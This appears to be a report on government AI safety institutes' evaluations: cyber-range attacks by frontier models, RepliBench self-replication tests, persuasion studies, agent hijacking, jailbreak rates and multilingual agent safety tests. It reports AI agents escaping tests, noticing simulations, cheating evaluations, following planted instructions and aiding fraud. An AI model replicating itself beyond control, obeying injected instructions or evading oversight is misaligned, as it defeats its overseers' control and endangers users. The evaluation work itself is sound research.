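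These results suggest that the gap between trained scientists and everyone else has narrowed in planning and troubleshooting. They do not establish that a novice could make a weapon, which would also require materials, equipment and practical skill. The published tests measure only some of those.

### Self-replication

RepliBench is the institute's set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself beyond its operators' control. The skills include passing financial services' identity checks, buying computing power from a cloud provider, copying a model onto a new machine and keeping it running there.

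The Trends Report gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

In a real attempt, a model would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI considers current models unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory and found no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself without instructions. The test therefore gives early warning of abilities but does not measure whether a model would try to use them.

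### Persuasion and social effects

The institute ran large experiments to test how well models persuade people. Participants gave their views on a political issue, discussed it with a chatbot and then gave their views again. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group that did not have the conversation. The institute published the study in *Science* in December 2025.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. With that training, small models that anyone can download could rival larger and more expensive ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, the most effective strategy was instructing a model to fill the conversation with facts, but this made its claims less accurate.

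A second study, of everyday use, had more reassuring results. The institute surveyed almost 2,500 British voters about the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the vote. In an experiment, asking a chatbot about political issues and searching the internet both increased people's belief in accurate information and reduced their belief in false information, by almost the same amount.

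The two findings are compatible because the first study measured what a model can do when someone sets it up to change minds, while the second measured what happens when people ask it for information. AISI acknowledges that other research has found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

The institute also studied emotional dependence. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. When a popular companion service went down one day in June 2025, users of an online forum about it posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. Forum users are not typical of the public, but the episode is evidence that some people had come to depend on the service.

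### Simulated attacks in 2026

By early 2025, the institute's staff wanted to replace public hacking puzzles with their own cyber ranges. Mahmoud Ghanem, who worked on the ranges, gave the reasons in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). His main complaints were that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and rarely included defenders who watch for intruders. The institute planned to give its own ranges varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software.

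Early in 2026 the institute tested seven models on two of its own cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which the designers planted a weakness. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second soon afterwards. The testers had instructed both models to attack.

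GPT-5.5 also did well on shorter tasks. It averaged 71.4% on the hardest set, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. It took about ten and a half minutes to solve one task that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 12 hours. The margins of error, as reproduced on the blog monkfrom.earth, are about eight points for GPT-5.5 and nine for Mythos Preview, so the two models are statistically indistinguishable on these tasks. GPT-5.4, at 52.4%, was probably weaker than both.

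The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit used for the February estimate of the doubling time. The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system. Results were still improving when models reached the limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

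| Range | Model | Results published | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April and May 2026 | 2 of 10 in the first account, 3 of 10 in the second |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
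| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos was better at The Last Ones, because the difference between three successes and six could easily arise by chance. The evidence is much stronger for the change from no model completing the range to several doing so.

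### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest test, a simulated company network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route to the target.

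The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has separate areas for corporate, management and research systems, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated security software. A model begins on its own machine without a login. The testers tell it to gain administrative control of the research area but give it no hints. It proves success by presenting a credential from the administrator's account.

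GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical problem stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's real rate under these conditions was probably higher than that.

Press accounts gave very different times for the same test because some reported the fastest run and others the median, the middle value when the runs are in order. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which quotes the technical report, gives the medians:

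- GPT-6.2 Astra: 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run
- GPT-6 Astra: 42.6 hours and $429 per run

The "five hours" in several headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run is a better guide to what an attempt normally requires. It also shows why token limits matter, since it used about 29 times the 2.5 million tokens the institute allowed when it calculated the February doubling time.

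The models surprised the institute's staff by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which the institute had not observed in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, told the Guardian that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute had raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, but the models still outpaced them.

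The institute published several reasons for caution. Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that protect the public versions.
- No security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
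- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

The most serious problem was a misconfigured router in the range, which let the models reach internal systems that the designers had meant to keep out of reach at the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore measured what the models could do once inside a network, not whether they could break in from outside. The next version will test starts inside and outside the network separately.

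Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. A better scaffold, a bigger budget or a skilled person guiding the model could improve the results, and the institute regards its findings as a minimum. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Attacks by people using models are probably the more common threat, because criminals are unlikely to let a model work entirely on its own.

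Alongside the test results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Organisations should treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

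That reading is reasonable. The error in the range weakens the claim that the models overcame a hardened network without help from a design flaw, but it does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt while the two Astra models succeeded on every completed attempt.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Safeguards and staged releases give defenders time only while the strongest models stay under their developers' control. Developers lack that control over open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. The institute therefore measures how long open models take to match the best closed ones.

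The Trends Report put open models four to eight months behind the frontier, using outside data for both figures. The four-month figure came from a general index of AI performance and the eight-month figure from METR's time horizons. The institute suggested that the figures might differ because developers behind the frontier concentrate on well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

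In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published its own measurement of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In a joint test with the US centre the same month, another open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models.

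OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027. Haigh used a range of four to six months and expected comparable skills to become available in open models during 2027. These estimates assume that the gap on the institute's tests also holds for long attacks such as Zero Energy. If open models are weaker at long tasks, as the institute suggested, defenders may have more time.

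### What the institute added to existing evidence

Much of the general picture was already public when the institute published it. Shortly before the Trends Report appeared, OpenAI announced that its models' scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, described a similar change in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, with earlier models routinely failing at basic skills and later ones performing substantially better. METR developed the time-horizon method, and the Trends Report's comparison between open and closed models used outside data.

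Public reports had also shown before December that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, and had already placed the model at the highest risk level in its own safety framework. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported an average success rate of 59% on simulated attacks from start to finish, up from 27% for Sol.

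Zero Energy added a test that the developer had not designed, on a network without a planted weakness. Planted flaws can be easier for models to exploit than genuine ones. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine frontier models, nearly all could exploit a planted flaw, but all scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Irregular also used real software and hardware for part of its evaluation. In that part, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the most difficult ones, which is useful context for a perfect score on a single simulated network.

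The institute's own measurements are most useful where companies have less reason to publish. A developer gains little by calculating how soon a free model will match its product, or by showing that a model becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive. The experiments with non-experts in biology are also valuable because they compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, a difference that testing the model alone cannot measure.

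The institute can also run the same private tests on several companies' models, but it gave up much of this advantage in the Trends Report by not naming models or developers. For example, readers could learn that some systems had much weaker safeguards than others, but not which ones. The 2026 cyber evaluations name the models, so governments and customers can compare them directly.

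## What has the US centre published?

The US centre names the models in its published assessments, but it has published far fewer assessments than it has completed. Its publications up to late November 2026 include two reports on American models (both produced with the British institute), six assessments of Chinese models, and a growing set of voluntary guidance for people who build and test AI. In May 2026 the centre reported more than 40 completed evaluations, most of which remain unpublished. The next month, White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments, although it has since released three on Chinese models.

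### The joint reports of 2024

On 19 November 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of their tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its skills in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. For comparison, they also tested the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The new model gained most in AI development. The American testers asked each model to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning system. On a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human result, the new Sonnet averaged 57% and the best comparison model 48%. The new Sonnet solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards and made the model answer requests it should have refused, as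 earlier research had found with other companies' models.

The report on o1 followed on 18 December. It covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The comparison group now included both versions of Sonnet. In the American cyber tests, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, while the best comparison model solved 14. It solved every challenge that any other model had solved, as well as three in cryptography that none of them had solved. But in the British testers' own set of tasks, o1 solved 36% of those at apprentice level, while the best comparison model solved 46%.

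A reader who saw only one of those results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about o1. With both published, readers could see that the ranking depended on the tasks and that neither model was far ahead of its rivals in cyber skills. The institutes acknowledged that they had limited time and resources, so a longer test might have revealed greater capabilities in both models.

### Six assessments of Chinese models

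The centre's release list includes no similar report on an American model after o1. Since then, American models have appeared mainly as points of comparison for Chinese ones. One reason is that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Another is that most of these models are open-weight, so the centre can test them without an agreement with their developers.

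| Published | Model | Developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Similar overall to an American model released six months earlier |
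| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Moonshot AI | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well behind the leading American models |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The first assessment compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones the centre built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak,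 the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates". His department has a mandate to promote American technology, which is a reason to read its comparisons carefully. But the centre has also published findings less favourable to American models. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported that the newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

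### How the centre measures the gap

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of the centre's method. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, the centre borrowed a technique from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the technique estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures:

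probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The centre then converts ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points that corresponds to about 14 times the odds. If GPT-5.5 solves a task nine times out of ten, the method predicts that V4 Pro would solve it about four times out of ten.

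The centre measures the gap in months by plotting scores against release dates and finding when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro had matched American systems that were only two months old.

The centre attributes much of this difference to the choice of benchmarks. It had committed to its own set before seeing any results, including two tests whose tasks are not public. One of these, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or the model's training data may already contain the answers, so a private test run by someone other than the developer is useful to anyone choosing between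 models.

The eight-month estimate gives five fields equal weight, but the results varied widely between them. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scored 46% to Opus's 63% in abstract reasoning. A buyer who cared mainly about mathematics would see almost no lag, while one who cared about programming would see a larger one.

### Hacking skills and missing safeguards

By the summer of 2026 the centre's attention had moved to what open models could do for attackers. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6's, a model four months older. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gives scores on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model receives a vulnerable version and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2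 captured 21% of the flags, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests the testers sent it, even when they used public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an attack without stating a bad motive. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks the centre tried succeeded, which is better than the 2025 DeepSeek results might have suggested. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

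The centre regards these safeguard results as a minimum estimate of the risk, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results may differ for customers of Z.ai's online service.

The joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK institute followed six days later. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the British simulation of an attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target machine, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The testers called the work preliminary because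 the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

The most recent assessment covered GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, cite the centre's finding that it was the most cyber-capable model of its kind. In their own tests, simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, so the centre's assessment gave readers a source without that commercial interest, at least for the claim about cyber capability.

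### Guidance and standards

The centre's other published work is voluntary guidance for developers and testers. The first was a draft from the new institute, which NIST released in July 2024, on managing the risk that someone might use a powerful model to cause serious harm. It covered the whole life of a model, from predicting possible misuse before training to monitoring the model after release. A second draft followed in January 2025. The centre's release list for November 2026 includes that second draft but no final version.

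Work on evaluation practice has grown since then, partly because the field's methods are weak. NIST acknowledges that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The centre's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers how testers should design, run and use automated benchmarks. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that testers should choose an explicit statistical model before they analyse their results. According to ExecutiveGov, it favours a family of statistical models that can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages do. The centre used a method from that family to score Chinese AI models. A third document, NIST AI 800-4, collects what practitioners and researchers have learned about monitoring AI systems after release.

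The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with *uplift*, the help that a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. NIST opened it for public comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February. The British institute measured uplift in experiments with biology novices. Few other testers have run such studies, so agreed methods could make the results easier to compare.

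AI agents raise different problems because they can act on bad instructions as well as repeat them. In January 2025 the American institute published hijacking tests on an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the institute's new attacks raised that to 81%. An agent that resists known attacks may therefore still fail against ones written specifically for it, and the centre has used both kinds in its later tests of Chinese models. It has also started an initiative on standards for agents and published research on how agents cheat in evaluations.

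Its most detailed advice for agents came on 16 October 2026, in a year when AI companies had disclosed their models' involvement in cyberattacks. The centre wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's civilian cyber defence body. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the ten practices address "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The agencies advise developers to

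- restrict a test agent's network access to a short list of approved destinations;
- try out the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them;
- restart training or testing only when senior leaders accept the level of risk;
- report incidents and near misses to the government voluntarily.

Outsiders can judge guidance more easily than test results, since anyone can read the documents and object to them. It is harder to tell whether anyone follows the guidance, because developers need not disclose which practices they use. Several of the documents are also still drafts. The centre's agreement to support AI evaluation in federal procurement may have more practical effect, since companies that want to sell to the government have a reason to do well on the tests.

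### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

When NIST announced in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, it had published five reports, two of them the joint reports from 2024 and the other three on Chinese models. Even if each DeepSeek model in the 2025 report is counted as a separate evaluation, the total is seven, or fewer than one in five of the evaluations completed.

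The true proportion may be lower, because the figure of 40 appeared in an announcement about agreements with American companies and may not include the Chinese models. In that case, only two of the counted evaluations, those of Sonnet and o1, had led to full public reports. NIST also did not define "evaluation", so one could be a two-week study of a whole model and another a single test of its chemistry knowledge. The number is evidence that the centre was busy and that developers kept giving it models, but readers can infer little from it about the quality of the tests.

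### The halt of 2026

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. By the following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Internal testing continued.

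The sources gave two explanations for the halt, and both may be true. One was that publication should wait until the new process was in place. The other was a struggle for control, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing and other officials believed the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. There is little sign that developers asked for the halt, since OpenAI was lobbying for a stronger centre at the time. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross's work on security and innovation.

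AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" and that members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped releasing its reports. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to Trump's new task force on AI and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

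AP's description is too broad. The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out about five weeks after the Wall Street Journal's report, and those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed by mid-September. The incident guidance and DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the centre, came out in October. The draft on uplift came out after AP's story. However, the centre's release list includes no new model assessment between the one on GLM-5.3 and late November, so AP's claim may hold for that period.

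The halt therefore seems to have been short or partial. The Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models is probably one reason those reports resumed first. The centre has not resumed reports on American models, but it had published no full report on one in the 18 months before the halt. The new restriction may have blocked reports that were about to come out, or it may have formalised a gap in publication that already existed.

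An earlier case suggests that NIST was politically cautious before this order. In October 2024 about 40 researchers in a separate NIST programme found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never released the finished study. People familiar with it told Wired that the agency wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too.

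### Can unpublished findings do their job?

A test can be useful even if its results are not published. If the centre finds that an unreleased model can help someone attack a power station, the developer and the agencies that protect power stations need to know at once. A public report at that point might help attackers more than defenders. Developers might also be less willing to hand over models without safeguards if they expected the results to be made public. And testers have to keep their questions secret, because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, as Scale AI's Max Fenkell told FedScoop.

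These are good reasons to withhold some details, but not to withhold whole reports indefinitely. The centre has already published GLM-5.2's scores on PortBench, with margins of error, without publishing the test. It also published its findings on Sonnet and o1 within about a month of each model's release, after the developers had seen them.

Without such reports, outsiders cannot check whether the tests were thorough, whether a developer fixed the problems the centre found, or whether officials softened the conclusions. Critics who spoke to AP feared that officials might soften them, because the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

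The limited outside evidence does not show whether the centre's confidential work is having much effect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. It also reports that the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, and that its findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. The centre's contributions may be classified, or the companies may have left them out. If its confidential tests do have effects that outsiders cannot see, the public has to take the centre's usefulness on trust.

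## What did the other national institutes and their network produce?

The institutes outside Britain and the United States have published little about particular frontier models. Japan's has written guides, Singapore's has led tests in many languages, and most of the others have contributed to joint exercises meant to improve testing methods. Unlike these institutes, the European Union's AI Office enforces a law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers as well as demand information from them. By late November it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests, but it had not announced a penalty.

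### Seven national institutes

The budgets in this table cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Country | Institute began | Size or budget | Most substantial published work | Role in testing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | 31 staff; ¥380 million in one supplementary budget | Guides to evaluation and adversarial testing | Mainly through joint tests |
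| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it | Tests of AI agents in nine languages | Co-led all three joint tests |
| South Korea | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned | Experiments on how model size and settings affect safety | Ran its own variations |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Paper on what evaluators should disclose | Mainly analysis of joint results |
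| France | January 2025 | Draws on staff of existing agencies | Revised method for automated grading | Ran its own variation |
| India | January 2025 | Work shared among universities and other partners | Research projects | None in the joint tests |
| Australia | Early 2026 | A$29.9 million | Cyber tests, run before the institute opened | Ran part of one joint test |

Japan's institute is the best documented. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, and has 31 staff, some of them on secondment. Japan's Cabinet Office describes the institute's budget and workforce as far smaller than those of the British and American institutes. The office puts Britain's initial £100 million at about ¥20 billion, roughly 50 times the Japanese supplementary budget.

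The Cabinet Office lists guides among the main achievements of the Japan AI Safety Institute. One sets out what evaluators should examine, and another covers red-teaming, or adversarial testing. The institute also has a software environment for safety evaluations and has convened a task force of Japanese and foreign organisations to improve it (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The institute's work involves 13 ministries and agencies (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), so coordination may take up much of the small staff's time.

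The Japanese government wants the institute to do more testing. A draft plan in December 2025 called for it to double its staff "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The Cabinet approved a revised plan on 14 July 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised concern about AI-assisted hacking (Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*). Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reports that the institute will evaluate models' cyber skills and seek access to the latest models through their developers and foreign governments. Officials would then use the results to press technology suppliers to fix their products. This would make the Japanese institute's work more like the British institute's, but both rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

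Singapore has the longest testing record of the seven. Its government gave the role of safety institute to the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, so the S$50 million also pays for other research. France similarly linked existing agencies for cybersecurity, computer science and measurement without creating a new legal body. Australia's scientists began testing before their institute started work. Researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, took part in a joint test published in 2025, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

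India's institute is the hardest to assess. India is not on the network's July 2026 member list, and its institute took no part in the joint tests. The Indian government has been more visible as the host of the international AI summit in February 2026.

### The network and its first two tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* committed members to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries at all stages of development, but it gave the network no authority over companies or its members.

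Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text, and its ability in several languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents the work as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing.

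The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Developers do much of their safety work in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and six other members took part. The United States had co-led the pilot but is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the next.

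### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design and results.

For the fraud and leakage tests, the participants collected 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Staff translated the tasks from English into eight languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also translated 132 simulated tools, such as ones for sending messages or reading files. Two unnamed models attempted every task in every language, for a total of about 2,800 attempts.

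The tasks were of three kinds, each with its own definition of safe behaviour:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
- A user makes a harmless request that is unclear or risky, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contains a password. The agent should ask for clarification or leave out the sensitive part.

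The larger model passed an average of 46% of tasks, and the smaller model 23%. The best results were worse than those in the worst category of the earlier chatbot exercise, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. Results were slightly better in English overall, but this difference came entirely from the larger model.

An agent could fail without causing harm, by refusing a harmless request or being unable to complete it. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures, so the smaller model's 23% does not mean it behaved dangerously in the other 77% of cases.

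The samples were also too small to rank most of the languages. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points from sampling alone, and each model attempted each task only once per language.

The exercise gave clearer evidence about automated grading. Two further models graded the agents' behaviour, and people graded it separately. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the people. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both models classified the request as harmless.

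Some agents appeared to recognise that they were in a simulation. One helped to create a false identity and apply for a US social security number, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly". The testers counted at least seven such cases in English. They attributed many of them to unrealistic tools but could not explain them all that way.

South Korea and France used the exercise to study the testing method. Korean staff varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models usually passed more tasks than smaller ones, with one exception that the testers could not explain. French staff noticed that the judges had to identify the type of each task before grading it, although the testers already knew it. They wrote shorter grading instructions without that step and tried them on another model.

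### What changes a cyber score?

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cyber tests on two open models, using 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from one benchmark and 79 tasks from another. Each model attempted each task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers then changed one condition at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the temperature.

The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than any setting did. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, but a higher temperature made one model less successful. Uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so evaluators on a small budget could run five attempts instead of ten and lose little precision.

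The results on token limits have held up less well. One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit barely raised its success rate. Both models gained little beyond a million tokens. The British institute, however, found that the stronger models of 2026 were still improving at 100 million tokens. Evaluators who applied the 2025 result to those models would have greatly underestimated them.

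The participants said they aimed to improve testing methods, and they did not treat the scores as their main result. They therefore left the models unnamed, so a government or company could not use the scores to choose between models.

### A new name and shared guidance

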